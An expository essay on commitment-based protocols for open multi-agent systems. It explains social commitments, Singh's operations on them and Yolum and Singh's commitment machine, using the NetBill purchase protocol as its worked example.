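# Commitment machines and commitment-based protocols for open multi-agent systems

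## Why independent agents need more than a fixed order of messages

A commitment-based protocol is a set of public rules for interactions between software agents built by different people or companies. For each message, the rules state what the agents owe one another once it is sent. Older methods instead fix the order of the messages. *Commitment Machines* (Yolum and Singh, 2001) gave the newer approach a formal model, the commitment machine, which now has a family of variants.

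An agent here is a program that keeps running and can perceive, reason, act and communicate. One agent might shop for a customer and another might sell for a merchant. "Customer" and "merchant" are roles that any suitable agent can take. A protocol is a public specification of how agents in given roles may interact, and it leaves their implementation open. A single sale, from the first message to the last, is one run of the protocol.

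These ideas become difficult in an open multi-agent system, where the agents come from several sources and serve different interests. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* concludes that such agents are autonomous, because their users are independent, and heterogeneous, because their designers are independent. The merchant's agent may ignore a request, and no customer has the authority to make it answer. One customer's agent may plan its purchases by logical inference, while another's is a short script. Agents can be autonomous without being heterogeneous, since two shoppers with identical software will still buy different things.

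### A purchase in six messages

NetBill is a payment protocol from the 1990s for selling electronic goods, such as software and documents, over the internet. The full version has eight steps and a trusted server that stands between the merchant and the banks. That server keeps a copy of the receipt, so a customer whose receipt never arrives has somewhere to turn. Yolum and Singh leave out the server and the banks and assume that every payment order clears. Six messages remain:

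1. The customer requests a quote for some goods.
2. The merchant sends a quote.
3. The customer accepts it.
4. The merchant delivers the goods in encrypted form, so that the customer cannot yet use them.
5. The customer sends an electronic payment order.
6. The merchant sends a receipt, which contains the decryption key.

The traditional way to write this down is a finite state machine. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a start state, a set of final states, and a list of transitions, each leading from one state to another by one action. The machine is deterministic if no action leads from the same state to two different ones. The machine for NetBill has seven states in a row, with exactly one transition out of each state before the last. The request leads from state 1 to state 2, the quote from 2 to 3, the acceptance from 3 to 4, the goods from 4 to 5, the payment from 5 to 6, and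 the receipt from 6 to 7, where the sale is complete.

A fixed order of messages has advantages. An agent that follows the machine only has to remember a number from one to seven and doesn't have to reason. Anyone watching the messages can also tell immediately whether an agent has sent one out of turn.

### What the machine leaves out

The trouble is that sensible traders do things for which the row of circles has no arrow.

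A merchant may want to advertise by sending a quote that nobody requested, but the machine allows a quote only from state 2, after a request.

A customer may want to accept before seeing a quote, perhaps because they trust the merchant to give a fair price, need the goods urgently, or do not care about the money. But the machine allows an acceptance only from state 3.

The merchant may also send the goods before the customer accepts, as software companies do when they let people try a program and ask for payment later. But the machine allows delivery only from state 4.

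None of these moves wrongs the other party, and each can save messages, yet an agent that makes one breaks the protocol. Yolum and Singh attribute this rigidity to state machines specifying which sequences of actions are legal but not what the actions mean. They make the same criticism of Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A Petri net can allow two steps to happen at the same time, which makes the order less strict, but it still doesn't specify what the messages mean.

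A fixed order also makes old trading partners go through safeguards they may not need, because many commerce protocols treat every participant as untrustworthy and build a safeguard into each step. Agents following such a protocol cannot handle surprises that human traders would settle quickly, for example by renegotiating a missed deadline at a discount. Lost and delayed messages are a separate problem, which this early work sets aside. How much they matter depends on what a protocol language assumes about delivery. *Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering MAS* (multi-agent systems) finds that these assumptions range from synchronous exchange to messages that may arrive in any order.

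A state machine can represent a flexible protocol if the designer adds enough states and arrows. For the three moves above, two new states and a few more arrows are enough, and Yolum and Singh draw them. But a state machine gives the designer no basis for deciding which arrows belong. It makes sense to send goods before any quote has been sent, but not to send a quote after the goods, and nothing in the numbers 1 to 7 marks the difference. The designer has to rely on intuition, and may leave out arrows that the agents need or add useless ones.

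In *Commitment Machines*, a conversation cannot begin with a payment. But Yolum and Singh point out in *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* that delivery, payment and receipt lead to the same final situation in any order, if the rules attach no preconditions to them. The orders differ in who bears the risk. If the merchant delivers first, it also promises a receipt upon payment, so the customer who then pays has a claim on the merchant. If the customer pays before the merchant has promised anything, the merchant owes nothing. A customer who trusts the merchant may still choose to pay first, and a designer who dislikes the risk can require delivery before payment. Order matters here because it affects what the parties owe each other, which a list of permitted sequences does not show.

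### Two ways to give a message meaning

Specifying what a protocol's messages mean requires an account of what a message does. Nearly all work on agent communication takes this account from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin's central idea is that speaking is a form of action. For example, someone who says "I promise to pay" is making a promise rather than describing one.

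Speech act theory separates an act from the words that carry it and from its effect on the hearer. Singh gives the example of asking someone to open a window. The request is the act, or illocution. The words are the locution, and the speaker may ask outright or only hint. The perlocution is the effect, in this case whether the hearer opens the window. It can be hard to tell which act a person's remark performs. This is easier for software agents because each message carries a label such as "request" or "inform", but it is still an open question what must be true for the label to apply properly.

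One approach defines a message's meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body with 56 members in 2002, adopted this approach for its standard library of message types. Under FIPA (2002), an agent that informs another of something must believe it, intend the other to believe it, and not already believe that the other knows whether it is true. An agent that agrees to a request informs the requester that it intends to do what was asked once any stated condition holds. Agents need not support most of these message types, but they must follow the library's definition of any they use.

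Beliefs and intentions explain why an agent speaks, and they connect what it says with what it does next. The most developed theory of this kind is joint intention theory, which treats cooperating agents as a team with shared goals. In this theory, an agent with a commitment to its partner pursues the goal until it believes the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. It then acquires a new goal of making sure that both of them know this, so it cannot simply drop the original goal without telling its partner. In *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, Levesque uses joint intentions to explain why people who work on a task together keep confirming, elaborating and asking for clarification. Theories that consider only each speaker's own plans have trouble accounting for these habits.

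The theory also helps designers. In *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, Smith, Cohen and colleagues (1998) analysed a small state machine in which one agent makes an offer and the other acknowledges it, declines it or says nothing. They found two quite different ways to read it. In the first, silence leaves the offer standing, as when a bystander opens a door for someone carrying parcels without waiting for a reply, and the helper may give up at any time without telling anyone. In the second, silence counts as refusal after a time limit, and an explicit acceptance binds both agents as a team. The state machine alone does not specify which reading is right, so on this point supporters of the mental-state approach and their critics share the same objection to bare state machines.

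In their analysis, though, they explicitly assume that the agents are sincere and believe each other to be sincere, that messages arrive reliably, and that the agents share a vocabulary and know which conversation they are in. This may be reasonable within a team that one organisation has built, but a merchant and a customer who have never dealt with each other cannot take sincerity for granted.

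Singh objects to defining messages by agents' mental states. The philosophical objection is that communication is public and mental states are private. Something takes place when agents exchange messages even if neither has the "right" beliefs. The practical objection is that nobody can check an agent's beliefs without access to its internal construction, and under current theories even full knowledge of that construction does not determine a unique set of beliefs. Suppose a merchant agrees to deliver and then does not. If mental states define the message, whether the merchant misused the word "agree" depends on what its program intended when it sent the message. Neither the customer nor a court that has only the messages can find this out.

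The practical objection seems to rule out using beliefs and intentions as the *only* public standard in an open system. It does not apply to using them to design one's own agents, which Singh allows.

Messages can instead be defined by the public commitments they create. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid even if the person did not mean to bid. Clicking "submit" on a website authorises a credit card charge, whatever the shopper intended. Singh builds on social commitments, in which one agent, the debtor, owes something to another, the creditor. A NetBill quote commits the merchant to send the goods if the customer promises to pay, and to send the receipt if the customer pays. Anyone who knows the protocol and has seen the messages can work out these commitments. Sincerity still matters, because an agent that informs another of something also commits to believing it. An insincere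 agent therefore breaks a public commitment, though it may escape detection.

*A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language based on Social Attitudes* accepts that outsiders can verify commitments but generally cannot determine mental states. It nevertheless considers the commitment-based definitions too little formalised and understood. This criticism was fair, and the definitions needed more exact work.

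### Three tests for a protocol

Yolum and Singh's *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (2002) sets three criteria for any way of specifying protocols. The criteria come from a slightly longer list by Singh, which also required a formal definition.

- *Meaningful*: the specification gives each message a content and does not treat it as an arbitrary token.
- *Verifiable*: an observer can detect an agent that fails to comply without examining its reasoning or its source code.
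- *Declarative*: the specification states what each action brings about, and leaves open how the agents get from start to finish.

Finite state machines are verifiable, because every transition is visible from outside, but they fail the other two tests. Definitions based on joint intentions give messages declarative content but are not verifiable. Yolum and Singh also consider a less obvious case, ConGolog, whose users describe actions by their preconditions and their effects on the facts. Suppose that a merchant sends a quote, the customer accepts, and nothing else happens. A record of facts shows a quote and an acceptance, but one would have to look inside the agents to learn whether anything is wrong. A record of commitments shows that the merchant owes the goods and that the customer must pay once they arrive.

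The 2002 paper treats a commitment still open when a run ends as evidence that an agent has failed to comply, but it does not develop a full method for policing agents.

A declarative specification leaves the agents to infer what situation they are in, which relies partly on logical consequence. One formula is a logical consequence of another if it must be true whenever the other is true. For instance, "the customer has paid" is a logical consequence of "the merchant has delivered and the customer has paid".

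A formula holds at a time if it is true at that moment, and later events may make it false. In the six-message NetBill, "the merchant owes the customer a receipt" holds only from the payment until the merchant sends the receipt.

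## What a social commitment is and what can be done with it

In NetBill, the merchant promises the customer a receipt if the customer pays. Once the customer has paid, the merchant owes the receipt. Commitment-based protocols use the same notation for the promise before payment and the obligation after it.

C(x, y, p, q) means that agent x, the debtor, owes it to agent y, the creditor, to bring about q if p holds. Here p is the antecedent and q is the consequent. The merchant's promise is C(merchant, customer, payment, receipt). After the payment it becomes C(merchant, customer, receipt), which has no antecedent. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) treats the conditional form as basic, so an unconditional commitment is one whose antecedent is always true.

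The "if" in a conditional commitment is stronger than the "if" of elementary logic, which makes "if p then q" true whenever p is false. On that weaker reading, every merchant would be conditionally committed to everyone who had not paid, simply because they had not paid.

The consequent is a condition in the world, so the debtor can choose how to bring it about. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, requires an objective test of whether the condition holds, though the condition may concern someone's mind. For example, an agent might commit to making the sky green or to making it appear green to the creditor. Giving the creditor tinted glasses would help only with the second commitment.

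The creditor need not be the one who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, the merchant is the creditor, although the customer gets the parcel. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh adds the case of a constable who commits to a district attorney to serve a subpoena on a citizen, who probably does not want it.

Singh's 1999 definition also includes the context, the group within which the commitment arises. For a sale on eBay, the context is eBay, which supplies the norms and acts as a court of appeal if the debtor and creditor have a dispute. Later papers often omit the context to shorten the notation, but it becomes important again when something goes wrong. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, a more recent paper by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, extends the consequent so that a debtor can commit to keeping a condition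 true, as when a firm promises to keep a website running.

### How a commitment begins and ends

A new commitment is normally conditional. It detaches when its antecedent comes true, and it remains active in both states. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, distinguish these ways for it to end:

- *Satisfied*: the consequent comes true.
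- *Expired*: the antecedent can no longer come true, so the debtor is free. An offer that lapses after thirty days ends like this.
- *Violated*: the antecedent has come true but the consequent never will, or the debtor cancels after the commitment has detached.

The consequent of a commitment can come true before its antecedent. Singh works through both orders for the NetBill receipt in *Formalizing Communication Protocols for Multiagent Systems*. If the customer pays first, the commitment detaches, and the merchant discharges it by sending the receipt. If the merchant sends the receipt first, the commitment ends immediately and no new one replaces it, a step Singh calls *eliminate*. The merchant then gains no claim to payment unless the customer has separately promised to pay. Since the receipt contains the decryption key, a merchant who sends it before the customer has paid or promised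 to pay may have given the goods away.

Early versions of the rules replace a conditional commitment with an unconditional one when it detaches. Singh later rejected this as a general principle. An unconditional commitment has an antecedent that always holds, so a rule that ends commitments whose antecedents hold would end every unconditional commitment. Keeping the conditional commitment is safer, and it does no harm because it follows from the unconditional one. For example, a merchant who owes a receipt outright also owes it if the customer pays.

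### Six operations and a book sale

Singh's 1999 ontology lists six things agents can do with a commitment. The table shows them for an unconditional commitment, with z as a third agent.

| Operation | Who performs it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor x | No such commitment | C(x, y, q) |
| Discharge | The debtor x, by bringing about q | C(x, y, q) | q is true and the commitment is gone |
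| Cancel | The debtor x | C(x, y, q) | The commitment is gone |
| Release | The creditor y or the context | C(x, y, q) | The commitment is gone |
| Assign | The creditor y or the context | C(x, y, q) | C(x, z, q) |
| Delegate | The debtor x, the new debtor z or the context, depending on the account | C(x, y, q) | C(z, y, q) |

The resulting state is the same whether the debtor cancels a commitment or the creditor releases the debtor from it. However, a debtor who cancels may face a penalty, while a creditor who releases the debtor gives up its own claim. Anyone judging the debtor's conduct therefore needs the history as well as the current list of commitments.

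An agent can perform five of the six operations just by saying so, if the circumstances are right. The exception is discharge, because announcing that a book has arrived does not make it arrive. However, an agent that committed to making an announcement can discharge that commitment by making it.

Singh and Chopra's *Correctness Properties for Multiagent Systems* describes a sale in which a shop, EBook, offers Alice a copy of *Brave New World* for $12. The offer creates the commitment C(EBook, Alice, $12, book). If Alice rejects the offer, she releases EBook from this commitment. If she accepts, she creates a commitment in the other direction, C(Alice, EBook, book, $12).

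Suppose she accepts and EBook delivers before she pays. EBook's commitment ends because its consequent has come true. Alice's commitment detaches, so she now owes $12 outright. Paying would discharge her commitment and complete the sale.

Extending the same sale illustrates the remaining operations. Alice delegates the payment to her bank, which replaces her commitment with C(bank, EBook, $12). EBook owes money to a distributor, so it assigns the claim to the distributor, which gives C(bank, distributor, $12). The bank then pays and discharges the commitment. If the bank had refused to pay because Alice's account was empty, it would have cancelled the commitment. If the distributor had decided that the $12 was not worth pursuing, it would have released the bank.

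Assignment changes the creditor but not the consequent, so the wording of the consequent determines who gets the money. If the consequent is "the creditor has $12", the distributor gets it. If the consequent is "EBook has $12", the distributor only acquires the right to demand that the bank pay EBook.

### How commitments left the agent's head

Artificial intelligence researchers had long used the word "commitment" for something inside a single agent. Planning research in the 1970s favoured "least-commitment" planning, in which a program puts off commitments to keep its options open for as long as it can. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, analysed intention as an agent's commitment to its own goals and specified when it may drop them. Groups of agents needed more than this, and Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions*, treated pledges to follow a course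 of action, together with conventions for reconsidering those pledges, as the foundation of coordination.

In *Social and Psychological Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1991), Singh distinguished internal commitments from social ones and warned against conflating them. The idea came partly from how organisations work. A paramedic nurse who gives a collapsed patient the prescribed dose of nitrates has done what the organisation expects, even if the patient dies. The organisation's procedures determine what the nurse owes it, and an observer can judge this without knowing what the nurse was thinking.

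An agent's commitments can differ widely from its intentions. Singh imagines an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It has a commitment to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of getting all 120 on board. It expects some of them not to show up, and it compensates anyone it turns away. This need not be deception, because the airline may sincerely believe that at most 100 people will come. An agent may also have a goal that matters enormously to it without promising anyone anything about it.

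Joint intentions come closer because they involve two agents, but they depend on mutual belief, in which each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh has several objections to defining commitments this way. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the offer stands even if Bianca made it only to keep Alessia away from another seller, and even if Alessia suspects this. A doubt at the hundredth level of nesting would end mutual belief, but it would not free Bianca from her offer. And when messages can take any amount of time to arrive, agents generally cannot create mutual belief by exchanging them. Commitments cannot be the same thing as mutual belief, because agents can still create commitments under these conditions.

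Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology to the subject, agreed that social relationships do not reduce to mental attitudes. But his 1995 account has more conditions than Singh's. As Singh describes it, the creditor must want what the debtor has promised, this must be mutual knowledge between them, and the creditor must accept the commitment. The debtor also commits not to oppose the creditor's complaints if it cancels the commitment.

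In Singh's counterexample, a university offers a student a research assistantship by letter and is committed as soon as somebody posts it, before the student has accepted the offer or knows about it. Castelfranchi's concern is that without acceptance an agent could "commit" to harming someone, which would make a threat look like an obligation to the victim. Singh replies that a malicious agent can do harm whether or not anyone accepts, and that a creditor can ignore an unwelcome commitment or release the debtor.

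The better argument for Singh's side is that the debtor is already bound between making an offer and receiving an answer, because the other agent can accept at any moment. An account that recognises commitments only after acceptance has no term for this state, and describing it would require adding something very like a one-sided commitment. Where acceptance matters, a designer can still require it by making it part of the antecedent.

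A commitment is owed to a creditor, who can release the debtor or assign the claim, whereas an obligation in traditional deontic logic applies to an agent without being owed to anyone in particular. Legal theory also has directed obligations, which one party owes to another, and Singh considers an active commitment to correspond to one of these. Commitments still differ from obligations in that they have a context, carry no moral overtone, and arise from the debtor's own communications, while a designer can impose an obligation by fiat.

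Singh's ontology then defines several older notions in terms of commitments. What an agent *ought* to do becomes a commitment that it has to the whole group and may not cancel. If Andy damages a borrowed car, he may have pledged to the owner that he would repair any damage. If he hits a stranger's car, he may follow a social convention that people pay for such things. Or he may take on a commitment because of a personal rule that good people fix what they break.

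Game theorists use "precommitment" in another sense, to mean that a player removes some of its own later options, or makes them worse for itself, so that others will expect it to choose what remains. A merchant who hands the goods to an escrow service before asking for money has precommitted, because it can no longer keep them. If the merchant only promises to deliver, it can still do everything it could do before, including break the promise, but the customer can now hold it to delivering.

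### Promises and claims

All the examples so far are practical commitments, in which the debtor is to bring something about. An agent can also make a dialectical commitment, which is to stand by a claim. Singh and Chopra give the example of someone who commits dialectically that the postman will ring twice. If the postman rings only once, that person was wrong and has to answer for the claim. Had the commitment been practical, they would have had to make sure that the postman rang twice, perhaps by asking him to.

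Practical and dialectical commitments can both concern the future, so tense does not separate them. A dialectical commitment, which is a claim, can also be about the past or the present. Baldoni and colleagues suggest using practical commitments when the debtor has the power to act, and dialectical ones when the debtor has the relevant knowledge or can get it.

The same message can create either kind of commitment. In the stock market, a broker's quote is normally a claim about the last price at which the stock traded. In ordinary commerce, a merchant's quote is normally an offer to sell at that price, and convention also determines how long the offer lasts. Singh gives thirty days for an offer between businesses and one minute for an airline fare. An agent that confuses the two readings could wrongly treat a broker's report of a past price as an offer to sell at that price.

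### Hard cases

Delegation affects two agents besides the old debtor. Alice's bank takes on a debt, and EBook gets a debtor that it did not choose.

In the 1999 ontology, the new debtor or the context performs the delegation, so Alice cannot transfer her debt to an unwilling stranger. In Yolum and Singh's 2002 rules, the old debtor performs it. This is harder to reconcile with the view that agents become debtors only through their own communications, but the new debtor can consent in an earlier communication, as a bank does when it agrees to honour its customers' payment orders.

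Neither version requires the creditor's consent. Both replace the old commitment, so if the bank fails to pay, the bank is responsible and EBook has no claim against Alice. Singh and Chopra's test of compliance seems to conflict with this. For them, a party complies if its commitments are discharged, whether or not it has delegated them, which suggests that Alice complies only once somebody has paid. They allow any chain of delegations that is finite, because a debt that agents pass on forever never gets paid.

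A debtor could exploit the bare rule by delegating every debt to an accomplice with no money. The 1999 ontology lets a group address this by adopting policies for each operation. A marketplace could require the creditor's consent or make Alice a guarantor through a further commitment, C(Alice, EBook, bank defaults, $12). The basic operations include neither protection, so a designer who needs one has to add it.

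A debtor can cancel a commitment alone, but conditions can restrict when. An early version of Singh's ontology attached a cancellation clause to each commitment. Setting the clause to "false" made the commitment irrevocable, and setting it to "true" let the debtor drop it at will. Other clauses set conditions, such as allowing cancellation only if the debtor had also cancelled some other commitment. The published version moves these conditions into the policies of the group. Yolum and Singh add that a debtor who cancels usually takes on a new commitment to compensate, as when a merchant who has run out of stock commits to a refund.

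The reason for cancelling can matter too. Singh compares a merchant who cancels and refunds the customer because a tsunami has destroyed the factory with one who cancels because prices have gone up. The marketplace may excuse the first merchant and revoke the second's right to trade. In an open system nobody can stop debtors from cancelling without the creditor's agreement, so the workable approach is to let them cancel and attach consequences to it.

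Partial performance causes a smaller problem. If a customer owes $9 and pays $3, the consequent "$9 paid" is still false, and none of the six operations by itself reduces the debt. Singh leaves this to the rules of the particular protocol, which replace the commitment to pay $9 with one to pay $6.

An antecedent can also come true in parts. Singh considers a pharmacy that commits to delivering medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer has shown the prescription, the pharmacy should owe the medicine on payment alone. This inference is safe if the conditions stay true once they become true, like "the customer has shown a prescription". It can fail for a passing condition such as "the prescription is on the counter", because the original commitment required both parts to hold at the same time.

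A different problem arises when the consequent already holds. Suppose that a protocol defines an offer as C(merchant, customer, payment, goods), and a merchant sends the goods along with the offer. A commitment is no longer active once its consequent is true, so the offer cannot have the meaning that the protocol gives it, even though no customer would complain. Singh solves this by defining the offer as "either the goods have arrived or the commitment holds". For a similar reason, a commitment to have the light on if the light is on does not count as a commitment, because it requires nothing of the debtor.

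Finally, the antecedent can itself be a commitment. The NetBill quote works this way, because the merchant promises the goods to a customer who promises to pay for them:

C(merchant, customer, C(customer, merchant, goods, payment), goods)

The customer's acceptance creates the inner commitment, which detaches the outer one. The merchant then owes the goods outright, although no money has moved.

Wan and Singh (2005), in *Formalizing and Achieving Multiparty Agreements via Commitments*, use this nesting to resolve circular conditions. Suppose that a buyer will pay if the seller ships, and the seller will ship if the buyer pays. They prove that no one in such a circle ever acts if each agent waits for its own condition to hold. Alice and EBook were in this position after she accepted, and their sale went ahead only because EBook delivered before it had to. Wan and Singh's solution is for one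 side to accept a promise in place of the action. The seller offers to ship if the buyer promises to pay on receipt, the buyer promises, and the seller ships. For larger circles, a coordinator can ask every agent whether it will drop its condition, and make all the commitments unconditional if everyone agrees.

Nesting does not remove every deadlock. If each of two agents will act only once the other has made an unconditional promise, neither promise ever becomes unconditional. Wan and Singh mention this case but do not analyse it.

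### Commitments without sanctions

Nothing in the definition forces a debtor to keep a commitment. One could object that a commitment without sanctions binds no one, since a selfish agent will break it whenever that is profitable. According to Singh, computer scientists new to commitments immediately ask how to guarantee that agents will keep them.

Modelling commitments does not guarantee that agents will keep them, and no other way of writing a protocol guarantees this in an open system either. An engineer who builds all the agents can program them never to violate anything, but then has little need to model commitments. Singh thinks that asking for a guarantee strangely assumes that agents would behave perfectly if nobody wrote down what they owed. Singh also argues that obscurity about what a message means is not a legal defence, in answer to the even stranger worry that a merchant becomes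 legally liable for an offer only when somebody models it as a commitment.

Commitments make it possible to tell that something has failed and who is responsible. If EBook has taken Alice's money and the sale ends with C(EBook, Alice, book) still open, then EBook has failed, whatever the reason. Singh imagines a trustworthy friend who promises a lift to the airport and never appears. An emergency would excuse him, but he would still have violated his commitment.

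Sanctions have to come from outside the commitment itself, and Singh and Chopra accept that enforcement requires additional assumptions. A marketplace can expel a merchant that breaks a commitment or take it to court, and other customers can avoid that merchant. A penalty can also be the subject of another commitment, as when a club's president commits to the members to punish any treasurer who embezzles.

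The objection is therefore right that a commitment does not by itself motivate an agent to keep it. Between strangers who will never meet again, with no marketplace or court to enforce it, an open commitment only records a loss. Penalties do not always deter agents either. The overbooked airline, for example, treats compensation as a cost of doing business. But a court or marketplace must establish who owed what to whom before it can punish the right agent, and commitments provide that information.

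They supply it only to agents that can see the relevant events. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, a shopkeeper commits to delivering goods to a client's home and hires a courier. When the courier hands over the parcel, the client knows that the shopkeeper has kept the commitment, but the shopkeeper does not. The shopkeeper finds out when the courier's tracking service reports the delivery. That report is a dialectical commitment, so the courier is accountable if it is false.

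## The commitment machine

After each message in a sale, the agents have to work out what the merchant and the customer now owe each other. In Yolum and Singh's commitment machine they can do this by logical inference. The designer of a protocol supplies three things, written as a triple ⟨M, Δ, F⟩:

- M is a finite set of *meanings*, the situations that a run can pass through.
- Δ is a finite set of actions, each with a stated effect.
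- F is a set of final meanings, taken from M, in which the agents may stop.

Unlike a finite state machine, a commitment machine doesn't specify a start state or list its transitions. Agents can start from any meaning if they accept the commitments already in force there, and the transitions follow from the effects of the actions.

### The language of meanings

A meaning is a logical formula. NetBill uses four basic propositions, *request*, *goods*, *pay* and *receipt*, and each becomes true once the customer or the merchant has sent the corresponding message. Formulas are built from these propositions with "and" (∧), "not" and an operator for commitments. In them, m stands for the merchant and c for the customer.

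Yolum and Singh treat a conditional commitment as an ordinary commitment whose content is an if-then statement. They write the merchant's promise of a receipt as C<sub>m</sub>(pay ⇝ receipt), which is C(m, c, pay, receipt) in the notation used so far. The arrow ⇝ stands for *strict implication* and appears only inside commitments.

Under material implication, the weaker "if" of elementary logic, "if pay then receipt" would be true until the customer pays. A commitment ends once its content is true, so the merchant's promise would end as soon as the merchant made it.

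Strict implication avoids this because Yolum and Singh define p ⇝ q as false whenever p is false. Their definition is stronger than the usual strict conditional. The Open Logic Project's *The Strict Conditional* defines the usual one as a material conditional that holds necessarily, so it can be true when its antecedent is false.

The extra strength has an awkward side effect in the formal semantics, where an agent has a commitment if the commitment's content holds on every course of events that the commitment picks out. Since "pay ⇝ receipt" can hold only where "pay" holds, the merchant's promise of a receipt also commits the merchant to the customer's paying, which no merchant means to promise. The rules that follow do not depend on this part of the semantics, so the side effect does not change the NetBill calculations.

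### Conditions and rules

M has to contain "true", the meaning that records nothing, and must not contain "false". No two of its members may be logically equivalent.

The condition on F is that any meaning in M that entails a final meaning is also final. Every formula entails "true", so "true" can be final only if all the other meanings are too.

An action is a pair ⟨a : e⟩, where a is the name of a message and e is its effect. The machine can move from meaning q to meaning r by this action exactly when

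(q ∧ e) ⊢ r,

that is, when r is a logical consequence of q together with e. Three reasoning rules specify how commitments change along the way:

1. C(x, y, p) ends when p becomes true.
2. C(x, y, p, r) ends when p becomes true, and C(x, y, r) replaces it.
3. C(x, y, p, r) ends when r becomes true before p does, and nothing replaces it.

The three rules are the discharge, detachment and elimination of commitments. To calculate a transition, one adds the effect to the current meaning, applies the rules, and looks for members of M that follow from the result.

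### NetBill as a commitment machine

Four abbreviations keep the formulas short:

- *accept* is C(c, m, goods, pay): the customer will pay if the goods arrive.
- *promiseGoods* is C(m, c, accept, goods): the merchant will send the goods if the customer accepts.
- *promiseReceipt* is C(m, c, pay, receipt): the merchant will send a receipt if the customer pays.
- *offer* is promiseGoods ∧ promiseReceipt.

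The machine has eight meanings, whose numbers do not all match the seven states of the original state machine.

| No. | Meaning | What is still owed | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | Nothing | No |
| 2 | request | Nothing | Yes |
| 3 | offer | Nothing yet | Yes |
| 4 | C(m, c, goods) ∧ accept ∧ promiseReceipt | The goods | No |
| 5 | goods ∧ C(c, m, pay) ∧ promiseReceipt | The payment | No |
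| 6 | goods ∧ pay ∧ C(m, c, receipt) | The receipt | No |
| 7 | goods ∧ C(c, m, pay) ∧ receipt | The payment | No |
| 8 | goods ∧ pay ∧ receipt | Nothing | Yes |

There are six actions, one for each message.

| Message | Sender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer | request |
| Quote | Merchant | offer |
| Acceptance | Customer | accept |
| Goods | Merchant | goods ∧ promiseReceipt |
| Payment order | Customer | pay |
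| Receipt | Merchant | receipt |

Suppose the merchant opens with a quote that nobody requested, a move the original state machine forbids. The current meaning is "true" and the effect of the quote is *offer*, so *offer* follows and the commitment machine moves to meaning 3.

The customer then accepts, which makes *accept* true. Because *accept* is the antecedent of *promiseGoods*, rule 2 replaces *promiseGoods* with C(m, c, goods). This commitment, *accept* and *promiseReceipt* together make up meaning 4.

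When the merchant sends the goods, rule 1 ends C(m, c, goods). Rule 2 turns *accept* into C(c, m, pay), because the goods have arrived. The result is meaning 5, in which the customer owes the payment.

From here the original state machine allows only the payment, but the commitment machine also allows the merchant to send the receipt first. In that case rule 3 ends *promiseReceipt*, and the machine moves to meaning 7. The customer has the decryption key and still owes the money, so the merchant has in effect sold on credit. Payment then moves the machine to meaning 8, which it also reaches, through meaning 6, if the customer pays first.

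If the customer instead pays first, starting from "true", the effect is *pay*. The only meaning in the table that follows from *pay* is "true", so the machine cannot record that the money has arrived, even though the customer can still send it. A designer therefore controls a protocol's flexibility by choosing which meanings to include.

This choice also excludes two of the moves that motivated the approach. The table has no meaning for a customer accepting before seeing a quote, or for a merchant sending the goods before anyone has accepted. In a longer technical report on the same machine, Yolum and Singh add the two missing meanings, *accept* and *goods ∧ promiseReceipt*. They make both final so that a customer whose acceptance gets no answer, or a merchant whose trial copy nobody buys, can stop there.

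This violates their own condition on F. Meaning 4 entails *accept* and meaning 5 entails *goods ∧ promiseReceipt*, so both would have to be final, although the merchant still owes the goods in meaning 4 and the customer still owes the payment in meaning 5. The condition assumes that adding something to an acceptable ending gives another acceptable ending, which is false when the addition is an open unconditional commitment. The later version in Winikoff, Liu and Harland's *Enhancing Commitment Machines* avoids the problem by treating a state as final when it contains no such commitment.

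### Compiling the machine

An agent that can process logical formulas can run a commitment machine directly. For simpler agents, Yolum and Singh give a procedure that compiles the machine into a finite state machine. The commitment machine's meanings become states, its final meanings become final states, and "true" becomes the start state. The agent then needs only a constant amount of memory and does not have to process logical formulas.

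Choosing the transitions is the difficult part, because the transition rule allows too many. The machine may move to *any* meaning that follows, including ones that leave out most of what has happened. Suppose the customer owes the payment in meaning 5 and sends a request for another quote. *Request* follows from the combined formula, so the machine may move to meaning 2, which is final. The customer still owes the money, but the machine no longer records the debt.

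Two restrictions remove such moves:

- **Restriction 1:** a transition must not lead to a meaning that the current meaning already entails.
- **Restriction 2:** a transition must lead to the strongest meaning available, one that entails every other meaning the action could lead to. If there is no such meaning, the compiled machine has no transition for that action.

The technical report works through a small example with the meanings "true", *offer*, *accept* and *offer ∧ accept*, and one message each for offering and accepting. If the customer accepts when the meaning is *offer*, then *offer*, *accept* and their conjunction all follow, and Restriction 2 selects the conjunction. The compiled machine has four transitions, which allow the two messages in either order.

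*The result is deterministic.* Suppose one action led from the same state to both r and s. By restriction 2, r entails s and s entails r, so they are equivalent. M contains no two equivalent meanings, so r and s are the same state.

The result is sound, meaning that the commitment machine can generate every run of the compiled machine. The proof is short because the compiler only selects from transitions that the commitment machine already allows and keeps the same final meanings.

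Soundness alone is easy to get, since a machine with no states at all is sound. It is just as easy to make a machine that allows every permitted run, by including every conceivable transition. A useful compiler has to do both, and here NetBill causes trouble. Applying the procedure to its table leaves eight transitions:

- from 1 to 2 by a request, and from 1 to 3 by a quote;
- from 3 to 4 by an acceptance;
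- from 4 to 5 by the goods;
- from 5 to 6 by the payment, and from 5 to 7 by the receipt;
- from 6 to 8 by the receipt, and from 7 to 8 by the payment.

There is no transition from meaning 2 to meaning 3. If the merchant answers a request with a quote, both *request* and *offer* follow, but neither entails the other, so restriction 2 excludes the transition. No other message leads out of meaning 2 either, so a customer who asks for a quote cannot go any further. The compiled machine can run a sale that begins with an unrequested quote, but not the six-message sequence that NetBill started from.

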